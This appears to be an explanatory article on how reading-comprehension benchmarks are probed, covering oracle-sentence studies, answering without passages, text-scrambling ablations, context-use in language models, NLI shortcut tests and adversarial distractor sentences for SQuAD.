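| Missing word | All 20 sentences (%) | Last sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| Common noun | 31.6 | 24.8 |
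| Verb | 48.8 | 45.0 |
| Preposition | 34.1 | 37.9 |

The scores for names are almost identical, but they are also very low. Hill and colleagues got 33.5% by always choosing the candidate that occurs most often in the passage. Another memory network that Kaushik and Lipton trained, which stores five-word windows, scored 29.1% with no real passage. So the sentence-storing network was gaining little or nothing from the 20 sentences, and removing 19 of them did not lower its score. For common nouns, where the sentences did help, removing them lowered its score by 6.8 points.

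Hill and colleagues had already found a similar failure in recurrent language models, which predict words from the words around them. These models correctly filled in 40.8% of the missing names from the question alone and 41.8% with the passage. The passage helped people far more, so it contained information that the models failed to use.

The Gated-Attention Reader benefited from the passage nearly as much as human readers did. The passage raised its accuracy by 24.3 points on names and 16.7 on common nouns, compared with 29.6 and 17.2 for humans. Kaushik and Lipton did not test the network on the last sentence alone, so their results don't show how far back the useful text was. The network also may not have combined much information from across the passage, since Hill and colleagues' model, which used five-word windows, came within about eight points of it on names.

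The claim is better supported for prepositions. The window-storing network scored slightly higher without the passage (56.9%) than with it (55.2%), and people gained only about three points from reading it.

### The sentence that contains the answer

In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) first counted by hand the fewest sentences needed to answer each of 50 SQuAD questions. One question had no answer even in the full paragraph. Of the other 49, 92% needed one sentence, 6% needed two and 2% needed three or more. With a sample this small, the true share of one-sentence questions could be anywhere from about 80% to 98%.

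One question that needed at least three sentences to answer asks whom Nikola Tesla called in the middle of the night. The paragraph introduces the journalist Kenneth Swezey, then reports that Tesla "called him at 3 a.m.", and then gives Swezey's description of the telephone waking him.

They also sorted 50 questions from TriviaQA by how many sentences were needed to answer them. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia articles as evidence, and its documents average 488 sentences, compared with five for SQuAD's paragraphs. Six of the 50 questions had no answer in the documents. Of the rest, about 64% needed one sentence and 32% needed two. Questions that needed two sentences were much more common than in SQuAD, but hardly any question needed more than a tiny part of the text.

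Min and colleagues then trained and tested DCN+, a strong SQuAD system, on only the oracle sentence, the one that contains the right answer. Its F1 was 85.1, against 83.1 with the full paragraph. It also correctly answered 93% of the questions that the full-paragraph version had answered correctly. Of 50 remaining errors they examined, 58% were acceptable answers worded differently from the reference answer, so missing context was not the main reason for its failures.

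This makes SQuAD look like a test of reading single sentences, but the network also gets a hint. Someone who already knows the answer picks the oracle sentence, so the choice gives away roughly where the answer is. If the bakery passage ended with "Cole grew up in York", a program looking for the city of Cole's shop would have to choose between two cities. The oracle sentence, about Ruiz opening the bakery, mentions only Leeds.

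In a five-sentence paragraph, this hint removes about four-fifths of the text in which a program could go wrong. It should help more in longer texts, and the results fit that. The oracle sentence raised the F1 of a simpler reader, which Min and colleagues call S-Reader, by 4.4 points on SQuAD and by 11.7 points on NewsQA, where articles have about 20 sentences. By Lai and colleagues' comparison, NewsQA also has more questions that need several sentences, so it should have benefited less if the loss of context were the main effect of the cut.

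Researchers now sometimes avoid giving a model only part of a passage. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) compared how well language models answer questions about the same article in different languages. They supplied whole articles in their main experiment, partly because supplying only the target paragraph would have leaked the answer's location and made their multi-paragraph questions impossible to answer.

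### Letting a program choose the sentences

Min and colleagues also ran a version without this fault. They built a sentence selector, a small network that scores each sentence by how likely it is to answer the question, and gave the reader only the sentences that scored above a threshold. The selector learned from examples with marked answers, but at test time it has only the question and the passage, so its choices can't depend on knowing the answer. Their main aims were speed and resistance to misleading sentences.

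At one setting, the selector kept an average of 1.9 sentences per SQuAD question, and the answer was among them 99.3% of the time.

| Reader and test | Full text (F1) | Oracle sentence (F1) | Selected sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Reader, SQuAD | 79.9 | 84.3 | 79.8 |
| DCN+, SQuAD | 83.1 | 85.1 | 80.6 |
| S-Reader, NewsQA | 63.8 | 75.5 | 63.2 |

S-Reader lost almost nothing on either test. The selector scores each sentence separately, so nothing combines information across sentences before the reader, which then sees only one or two sentences for most SQuAD questions. This system still matched one that had the whole paragraph. That is better evidence than the oracle result for the claim that reading more of the paragraph rarely helps on SQuAD.

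DCN+ lost 2.5 points. It may have been using some of the discarded sentences, or the selector may have suited it less well because the selector's first layers came from S-Reader. In an example from the paper, the question is which theory states that slow geological processes are still occurring. One sentence mentions a book that promoted uniformitarianism, and the next begins "This theory states that slow geological processes have occurred". The selector kept the second sentence, which resembles the question, and dropped the first, which contains the answer. A reader with the full paragraph could connect the two.

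On TriviaQA, S-Reader scored slightly higher with about ten selected sentences than a version with 69 (60.5 against 59.6). Selection doesn't work as well everywhere. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026), which tests much longer texts, reports that language models averaged an F1 of 0.73 for finding a paper's hypothesis when given the right paragraph, but 0.50 with the best automatic selection. Finding the right place in a full article is a large part of the task, and models given the right paragraph don't have to do it.

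The oracle and selector experiments do not show that the full-text readers themselves used one sentence, because they compare networks trained on different inputs. DCN+ with a sentence can give 93% of the correct answers that DCN+ with a paragraph gives and still reach them differently. The same limit applies to later work by Sugawara and colleagues (2020), who kept only the sentence most similar to the question.

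### Answers that come from training

The networks of 2018 learned mostly from the question sets. Large language models first learn from enormous amounts of text, often including the Wikipedia articles that the tests draw on, so they can also answer some questions correctly from memory, without reading the passage.

QANet matched the reference answer on only 0.6% of SQuAD questions when random words replaced the passage. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with three billion parameters, small by current standards, answered 39.7% correctly with no passage. The same kind of model scored 1.9% after training on text with the names hidden. Hermann and colleagues had hidden names in the test for a similar purpose. QANet's score is not strictly comparable with the 39.7%, since QANet had to extract its answer from the random words, but a gap this large is hard to explain without memorised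 facts.

Models can answer some questions without the text even when the questions are supposed to require several documents. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, removed the text from HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue, three collections of multi-hop questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still gave the exact answer to 41%, 35% and 27% of the questions, respectively. With the text, it scored 69% on HotpotQA and 72% on 2WikiMQA. It may not have needed the documents for more than half of the HotpotQA questions it got right.

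Some correct answers given without a passage come from luck rather than memory. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of questions about document collections, tested six leading models by telling them to guess without any documents. It estimated that luck on yes-or-no and either-or questions accounted for about 3% of the whole test, and it counted correct names, dates and values separately as memorised.

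In multiple-choice tests, the options also contain clues. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, trained a network on an enlarged version of the RACE school exams with the passages removed. It scored 59.1%, against 86.8% for a network with the passages and 25% for guessing. In one example, the question is whom a charity helps, and "sick children" is the obvious choice. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), language models did better than chance even when they received the options without the question.

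Test makers can filter out questions that models can answer without the passage. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, gave three language models all 1,604 questions without the files and removed 190 that more than one model answered correctly. A model with more stored knowledge may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions.

### Does memory replace reading?

A model that can answer without the passage may still use the passage when it has one. Researchers can only find out by giving it a passage that contradicts what it has memorized.

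Fang and colleagues left the documents unchanged and had GPT-4o rewrite the questions so that the original answers should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o did so for 18%. This suggests that the models were sometimes reciting memorized answers. But the original answers were also still in the documents, so local matching could produce the same error, and some rewritten questions may still have had the same right answer.

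In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed the passages instead. They wrote 12 questions for each of the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They then made ten fictitious versions of each passage by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, using rules that kept the text consistent. For example, if a passage divides fourteen casualties into nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also have to add up.

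All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, the models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Familiarity therefore helps even when the passage contains everything a reader needs. Memory may not explain the whole loss, though, because invented names are also rarer strings of letters, which may make them harder to process.

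When a model failed on a changed reasoning question, it gave the original, real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. A model couldn't have memorised a fact about an invented space programme, so when it got a changed answer right, it must normally have taken that answer from the passage. Recent models evidently do read these short texts, but the experiment doesn't show how many sentences they combine.

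As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the facts with fictitious ones, accuracy fell, reached its lowest point when about half were fictitious, and then partly recovered. Stored knowledge seems to interfere most when a passage is about familiar things but contradicts what the model learned about them. *NanoKnow* (2026) found a related effect in a family of small language models whose training text researchers can search. Even with a passage, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers occurred in the training text.

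### More of the passage, a little at a time

Raina and colleagues also gave the network trained on full passages only the first part of each one, increasing the share in steps of 10%. On three written tests, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line. They took this to mean that the useful information is spread evenly through the passages.

The shape of the line also bears on evidence scope. Suppose a question depends on k sentences that stand at random, independent places. The probability that the first fraction t of the passage includes all of them is tᵏ, so the expected accuracy is

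a(t) = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀)tᵏ

where a₀ is the accuracy with no passage and a₁ the accuracy with all of it. Half the passage should bring half the possible gain if k is 1, but only a quarter if k is 2. A straight line therefore fits questions that depend on a single place. It doesn't have to be a single sentence, since two neighbouring sentences would usually arrive together and give nearly the same line. On DREAM, a test about conversations, accuracy rose slowly at first, which Raina and colleagues attributed to evidence that is more scattered.

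In one test, the network had to decide which side a speaker was on from the transcript of a recorded debate speech. It was 64.5% accurate with the first 20% of the transcript, 52.5% with the last 20%, and 65.0% with the full text cut off at 512 tokens. Speakers tend to announce their position at the start, and the additional text barely improved accuracy.

With language models, a score on a partial passage is hard to interpret without also knowing the score with no passage. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, runs the same questions with no evidence, the full text, automatically retrieved extracts and the annotated supporting passages alone. The share of the possible benefit that a model gets from an input c is

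R = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

where S_c is the score with that input, S_no the score with no evidence and S_oracle the score with the supporting passages. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full text and 0.90 with the supporting passages. If one scores 0.10 with no evidence, R is 0.63. If the other scores 0.50 with no evidence, R is 0.25, and most of its apparent reading was prior knowledge or guessing.

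The five open-weight models Xia tested did better on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with the full text than with the retrieved extracts. Stronger retrieval narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. On these questions, unlike those in SQuAD, discarding text that looked irrelevant lowered scores. One likely reason is that the second fact in a chain often shares few words with the question. Xia notes that the ratio describes how scores respond to evidence, not what computation produces the answer.

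Shortening the input can also raise the score by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite all the evidence word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space. So a model that does better on an extract than on a whole book may have trouble with the book's length rather than with combining what it says. SQuAD's paragraphs average about 155 words, so length is unlikely to explain much of what Min and colleagues found.

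## Scrambling the text and deleting kinds of words

Researchers can also shuffle a passage's sentences, shuffle its words or delete every word of one kind, and then check whether a network still answers correctly. This lets them test for skills they can't isolate by shortening the passage, such as following a sequence of events or working out who did what to whom.

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues turned this idea into a general method and applied it to ten question sets. They wanted to measure the question sets, not the network.

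### What a correct answer on damaged text shows

Let f be a model, x a passage with its question, and y the right answer. Let σ(x) be the same passage and question after the researchers remove whatever a skill s works on. The rule is:

if f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, then x is solvable without s

One model is enough to apply it, because a single solution without the skill proves that such a solution exists.

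If the model answers x correctly but fails on σ(x), the question doesn't necessarily require the skill, because another model might succeed without it. Suppose a program answers "Who opened a bakery in Leeds?" by taking the name just before "opened". Shuffling the words of the sentence will make it fail. But a program that takes the only full name in the sentence mentioning a bakery will succeed, so the question doesn't require word order, even though the first program relied on it. The rule also doesn't apply to questions the model got wrong to begin with.

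The rule doesn't account for lucky guesses. If 100 four-option questions all required a skill, a model without it would still get about 25 right by guessing at random, and those questions would be wrongly classified as solvable without the skill. The method is therefore more reliable for whole question sets than for single questions, and a score on damaged text has to be compared with the score expected from guessing.

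### Twelve kinds of damage

Sugawara and colleagues used BERT-large, a Google network that, like RoBERTa, learns from general text before it trains on a particular task. They trained it on the original version of each question set and tested it on damaged versions. Five of the sets use span extraction and five are multiple-choice. The team used twelve kinds of damage and grouped them under reading and reasoning skills, loosely following the construction and integration phases of Kintsch's model.

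The table shows the percentage of its original score that BERT lost for eight of the twelve. On SQuAD, for example, shuffling the sentences lowered F1 from 91.5 to 90.3, a loss of 1.3%.

| Damage to the passage | SQuAD v1.1 | HotpotQA | RACE | Mean of ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence order shuffled | 1.3 | 15.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 32.1 | 32.2 | 13.3 | 21.5 |
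| All words shuffled | 60.7 | 62.9 | 24.9 | 38.4 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question kept | 25.1 | 73.4 | 24.3 | 30.4 |
| Function words deleted | 11.8 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Logical words deleted ("not", "if", "every") | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Pronouns deleted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Causal words deleted ("because", "therefore") | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

BERT evidently needed sentence order for few of the questions it could answer. The mean of 4.6% includes SWAG, a set whose passages are single sentences and so can't be reordered. Without SWAG, the mean is 5.1%.

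HotpotQA lost the most, 15.6%, as one might expect of questions written to require two passages, though not all of them do. But its texts are also unusually long, averaging 1,206 tokens (words or pieces of words), and BERT could take in only 512 at a time, so it read them in overlapping stretches. Shuffling can move two related sentences into different stretches, where the network can't connect them. It also mixes sentences from separate articles, including irrelevant ones. Some of the loss may come from these effects and not from lost discourse. But DuoRC, a set of questions about films, lost only 4.0%, even though its texts also exceed the limit, averaging 691 tokens.

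The mean for shuffled words includes a misleading result from SQuAD v2.0, where about half the questions have no answer in the passage. Shuffling all the words cut BERT's total score by 36%, but its F1 on the questions that do have an answer fell from 82.6 to 9.1. BERT mostly replied that there was no answer, which raised its score on the other half.

Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word with a code made of its part of speech and a number. "Virgin" became "noun7" wherever it occurred in one passage and a different code in the next. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in 1858 in Lourdes, and the passage says that she "reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". BERT, trained on such codes, picked out the three that stood for the saint's name. It could have done so by finding the part of the passage where the question's codes appear in a similar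 order.

This version of BERT scored an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD with a vocabulary of 248 symbols. Hermann and colleagues had hidden only the names, so their network could still use the meanings of all other words. This one had only parts of speech to use, so it could reach about two-thirds of its normal score by matching patterns. On HotpotQA, its F1 was 16.8. When the team removed the irrelevant paragraphs, it scored 56.4, compared with 76.3 with normal words. Pattern matching seems to work well when there is little text to search and badly when there are many similar places to choose from.

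The tiny losses from deleting pronouns and causal words are weaker evidence than they seem. A third of SQuAD's passages contain none of the causal words on the list, so deleting them changed nothing for questions about those passages. Readers can also often guess a missing word. In the story about John's cake, "John was annoyed" followed by "his sister had eaten his cake" suggests a cause with or without "because". Sugawara and colleagues anticipated this objection and examined 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from RACE with all function words deleted. Annotators could guess the relevant missing words in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but the answer never depended on the guessed words.

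### The most similar sentence is often the wrong one

Keeping only one sentence lowered BERT's SQuAD score by 25.1%, although Min and colleagues had found that the oracle sentence, which is chosen using the answer, is usually enough. The results differ because this ablation keeps the sentence that shares the most words with the question, and that sentence doesn't always contain the answer.

Sugawara and colleagues found in 2018 that the chosen sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions. If BERT kept its normal F1 of 91.5 on those questions and scored zero on the rest, its overall F1 would be 69.8. Its actual score was 68.5, so choosing the wrong sentence could account for nearly the whole loss.

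The 2018 results for BiDAF support this explanation. On questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, its F1 was 80.6 with the full paragraph and 82.8 with that sentence alone. Better sentence selection also helps. A standard method that gives rare words more weight put the right sentence first for 81.2% of SQuAD questions, and the selector that Min and colleagues trained did so for 91.2%.

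HotpotQA's loss of 73.4% is harder to interpret because the ablation can't separate two possible causes. Its texts average 48 sentences, so a system that relies on word overlap has many more chances to pick the wrong one, and many HotpotQA questions may also need information from a second sentence.

### Retraining and human readers

To account for BERT's unfamiliarity with damaged text, Sugawara and colleagues retrained it on such text for three of the ablations. The average loss fell from 38.4% to 19.9% for shuffling all the words, from 21.5% to 8.2% for shuffling words within sentences, and from 10.8% to 7.5% for deleting function words. Unfamiliarity thus accounted for about half or more of the original loss from shuffling words. They did not retrain BERT on text with its sentences in shuffled order.

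One of the retrained scores is suspicious because it rose when the words were shuffled. On HotpotQA, the network trained and tested on shuffled sentences scored 66.8, while the one with intact sentences scored 63.6. Shuffling can't add information about the world, but the method may have added a hint. To keep the answer in one piece, the team cut the text into pieces as long as the answer and shuffled those. A network trained on such text could perhaps learn to recognise the breaks and infer the answer's length. The method also disrupts the text less when the answer is long, since a four-word answer leaves the rest of the text in four-word pieces.

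The team then compared BERT with people on 20 questions from each of SQuAD and RACE, all of which BERT had answered correctly in their normal form. The table gives the percentage of questions that people judged solvable and BERT's scores on the same questions. BERT had trained on normal text, except in the test with codes.

| Damage | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, BERT | RACE, people | RACE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
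| Function words deleted | 100 | 86.7 | 95 | 90 |
| Words replaced by codes | 70 | 77.6 | 10 | 25 |
| All words shuffled | 40 | 53.3 | 30 | 75 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70 | 70.5 | 75 | 85 |

The widest gap is on RACE with all words shuffled. One question asks what we can learn about Chris Ulmer, a Florida teacher who begins each class by calling up his students individually to compliment them. In the shuffled version, "admiration", "calling", "individually" and "student" are scattered among hundreds of other words. BERT still chose the right option, that he praises his students one by one, but the annotators considered the question unsolvable.

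Sugawara and colleagues suspected that BERT was exploiting biases in the answer options that people don't notice. That is plausible, because BERT scored 41.0% on RACE without the passage. But the comparison also favours BERT, because people counted a question as solvable only if they could find a reasonable justification for the answer, whereas BERT got credit for every correct choice, including lucky guesses. If people had guessed at random on the 14 questions they judged unsolvable, they would have got three or four more right.

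### Shuffled sentences still hold most of their information

Sugawara and colleagues concluded from the small losses that most of the questions BERT could answer do not require understanding how adjacent sentences relate. But their ablation tests only whether a question requires the sentences to be in order.

In the bakery passage, a reader has to connect the last sentence with the first to find the city of Dana Cole's shop. Here is the passage with its sentences reversed:

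> Two years later the oven failed, and she sold the shop to a former employee, Dana Cole. Her brother Paul kept the books. Marta Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds in 2009.

The shuffled passage reads badly, but the only business in it is still the bakery in Leeds, so a reader can find the city by combining the two sentences. A network that combined sentences this way and one that matched single sentences would both lose little accuracy when the order changed, so the shuffling test can't distinguish them.

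A reader may also put the sentences back in order, using clues such as "Two years later", which is unlikely to begin a text. *BeDiscovER* (2025), a collection of tests of discourse understanding, includes this task. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, restored the exact order of 36% of one set of scientific abstracts, and 41% when it reasoned in writing first. A version with 0.6 billion parameters restored only 5% to 6%. BERT was not trained to restore order, so these results show only that shuffled text can retain many clues to the original order.

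Language models may not need to restore the order of scrambled text to work out its meaning. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) used fixed four-character expressions because a scrambled ordinary sentence often has several acceptable orders. The models frequently explained what a scrambled expression meant but failed to reproduce the original exactly.

Sugawara and colleagues checked whether annotators could reconstruct what an ablation had removed. They almost never could after the words had been shuffled. The study did not run this check, or the comparison with people, on text whose sentences had been reordered. A clearer test would use questions whose answers depend only on the order of the sentences. If a story reads "Paul moved to York. Paul moved to Hull." and the question is where he lives now, swapping the sentences changes the answer.

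### How language models use distant text

Human-written questions cover only what their writers thought to ask. Language models, which predict the next word of a text, allow a more general measurement, because researchers can scramble the earlier text and see whether the predictions get worse. They usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each actual next word. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

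*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM, the same general type of recurrent network as the readers of 2015 and 2016. Its predictions benefited from about 200 tokens of preceding text. Within that range, shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing it with unrelated text did. Beyond 50 tokens, the model apparently retained roughly which words had occurred, but not their order.

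Its use of repeated words fits this account. For words whose only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back, removing all the distant text raised perplexity by 12%, but removing just those occurrences raised it by only 2%. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the hidden states of recurrent readers mostly reflect nearby text, although a network trained to predict words may keep different information from one trained to answer questions.

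Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, can draw directly on any earlier word instead of passing information along one word at a time. But *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) found much the same limit in them. Shuffling text more than 50 tokens away changed the predictions only minimally.

Both studies scrambled the text only when testing. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new transformer for each kind of damage, so that unfamiliar input could not explain the loss. They gave the models 512 tokens of damaged text followed by normal text, and calculated

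A = (L_damaged − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

where each L is the average negative log-probability of the words to be predicted, with the earlier text damaged, intact or missing. A is 0 if the damage costs nothing and 1 if the damaged text is no better than none. The table gives it as a percentage, for words up to 256 tokens after the damaged text and for words 256 to 512 tokens after it.

| Damage to the earlier text | Up to 256 tokens later | 256 to 512 tokens later |
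|---|---|---|
| Sentence order shuffled | 17 | 14 |
| Groups of three words shuffled throughout | 31 | 50 |
| All words shuffled | 41 | 84 |
| Replaced with still earlier text from the same document | 55 | 69 |

Shuffling all the words removed most of the benefit of distant text, which seems to contradict the finding that order stops mattering after 50 tokens. This may be partly because the benefit was small. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so even 84% of that gain would be hard to see in a plot of total loss. The last row also counts against the idea that distant text supplies only a topic, since earlier text from the same document usually has a similar topic.

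The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 15% from shuffling words within sentences. That matches some of the results for the nearer words, but the loss for more distant words was between 35% and 55%, depending on how thoroughly the words were mixed. Shuffling whole sentences caused a much smaller loss. O'Connor and Andreas warned that the analysis might give very different results for question answering.

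Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, repeated this kind of measurement with two much larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The study covers 449 documents in seven languages, including novels, news and transcribed speech. Barenholtz measured the perplexity of 30 tokens from the middle of each document while giving the model more and more of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens, once in its normal order and once shuffled. Perplexity falls as a model gets more text, even if the text is random, so Barenholtz subtracted the improvement with shuffled text from the improvement with normal text to isolate the benefit of order.

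That benefit was still positive at nearly 1,000 tokens. It was roughly inversely proportional to distance, so a token 100 places back contributed about a tenth as much as one 10 places back. Because there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 places back as between 10 and 100, the two ranges contributed about equally in total.

Barenholtz also shuffled whole sentences. Their order had almost no effect beyond 100 tokens, or a few sentences. The benefit of keeping sentences intact, in any order, declined much more slowly and made up most of the long-range effect. This matches the 2021 results. The models use the meaning of distant sentences, not just the words in them, but seldom depend on the sentences' order.

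The size of Barenholtz's effect is uncertain because the study shuffles tokens, which breaks longer words into pieces and scatters them. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested both word and token shuffling by having language models extract answers from scrambled chains of reasoning for competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the words preserved 62% to 90%, but shuffling the tokens left two models with 1.3% and 3.3%. The same problem affects *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), which found that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rely less on words' overall frequency as they get more coherent text, but not as they get more shuffled tokens. O'Connor and Andreas shuffled whole words, so their results do not have this problem.

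Smaller disturbances reduce accuracy much less. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports a 0.6% drop in accuracy when 5% of the words move by up to five tokens. This leaves nearly every sentence readable, so the small drop is not evidence that models ignore word order.

### Large language models without nouns

For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on damaged text in November 2026. Their main task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a short premise and hypothesis and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Because the texts are short, the results help show what scrambling tests measure but are not direct evidence of how models read whole documents.

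They compared two collections of such pairs, MNLI and ANLI. The people who wrote the hypotheses in MNLI often left clues in their wording, such as "not" or "never" in contradictions. ANLI came later, and its writers were trying to fool strong models, which made such clues less likely. Suppose the premise is "Marta Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds" and the hypothesis is "Ruiz has never run a business". With the nouns deleted, these become "opened a in" and "has never run a". No one could work out the relation between them, but "never" still makes "contradiction" a good guess.

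To compare models with different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_normal − c)

Here c is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 33.3% with three possible answers. RoBERTa, a smaller network trained specifically on MNLI, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. On RACE, BERT scored 51.7% with all the words shuffled, which is 75% of its original accuracy but only 61% of its accuracy above chance.

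The table gives R without nouns. Its last two columns are for new pairs, described below.

| System | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
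| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which trained on the same data, kept almost the same share on MNLI although one is more than four times the size of the other.

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception. It kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI, and it also did better on ANLI than on MNLI with the text intact. This may mean that reasoning models depend less on clues in the wording, but the result comes from only one model, tested on 400 pairs from each collection.

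Damaged text also biased the models towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs without nouns, up from 52%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest, which raised the model's R from 22% to 49%. They could not do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, whose figures may therefore be too low. In earlier scrambling studies that used raw accuracy, some of the apparent loss of information may have been due to this bias.

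MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might also recognise its pairs from their training text. To check, the researchers searched a public collection of text much like the one used to train OLMo. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but 21% of MNLI's, the opposite of what we would expect if models had memorised MNLI. Pairs with a premise in the collection also held up no better than the others. Of 80 comparisons, seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance.

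The new pairs were a more direct test. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid the known clues. Fourteen volunteers checked the pairs, and 368 remained, of which 168 were in MNLI style, 148 had no known clues, and 52 came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. None of the models tested could have memorised these pairs, but when the nouns were deleted, all eight kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without known clues. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the seven models they tested kept more of their performance on the pairs without known clues (62% to 74%, against 42% to 59%).

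Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that models withstand such damage because the benchmark contains shortcuts, and that the results tell us more about the benchmark than about the model. There is good evidence against memorisation, but the known clues explain only part of the result. Without nouns, the models still kept 37% to 57% on the pairs written to avoid clues, much more than on ANLI. These pairs were easier than ANLI's, and the remaining words may have given other hints, such as overlap between premise and hypothesis.

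Background knowledge can have the same effect as a clue. On 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when given no evidence text. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were probably relying on medical knowledge.

All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact pairs without clues, so they could draw these inferences when the wording did not reveal the answer.

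## Adding misleading sentences and removing shared words

Researchers have also left the passage intact and added a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The right answer is still where it was, so a program that has understood the question should ignore the new sentence, while one that picks whichever sentence looks most like the question should choose it.

### Building a false match

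Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built misleading sentences for SQuAD in four steps. First, software changed the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" Second, the software took a fake answer of the same type as the real one, "Central Park", from a fixed list. Third, it combined the changed question and fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, five crowd workers each corrected the English, and three others threw out any version that was ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer.

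The procedure adds the surviving sentence to the end of the paragraph. If there are several versions, it tests each one on the system and keeps the one that lowers performance the most.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems on 1,000 questions after adding a misleading sentence to each paragraph. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when they used the most damaging version of the sentence, and to 46.6 when they chose a version at random. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a randomly chosen version added.

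The source of the wrong answers is better evidence for local matching than the size of the drop in scores. In four systems that Jia and Liang studied closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. Only 27.3% of people's wrong answers did, so most of their errors were ordinary mistakes. The systems were also misled less often when the original paragraph shared exact wording with the question. Among the questions that a group of BiDAF networks still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

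Two other procedures used strings of ten words that did not have to make sense. A search program swapped words, querying the network each time, until it found a string that lowered the score. One procedure could use words from the question, while the other could use only common English words.

| Text added to the paragraph | Average F1 of the four systems |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| One false match, chosen at random | 43.4 |
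| The most damaging false match | 31.3 |
| Ten common words, chosen by search | 46.1 |
| Ten words, including the question's, chosen by search | 6.7 |

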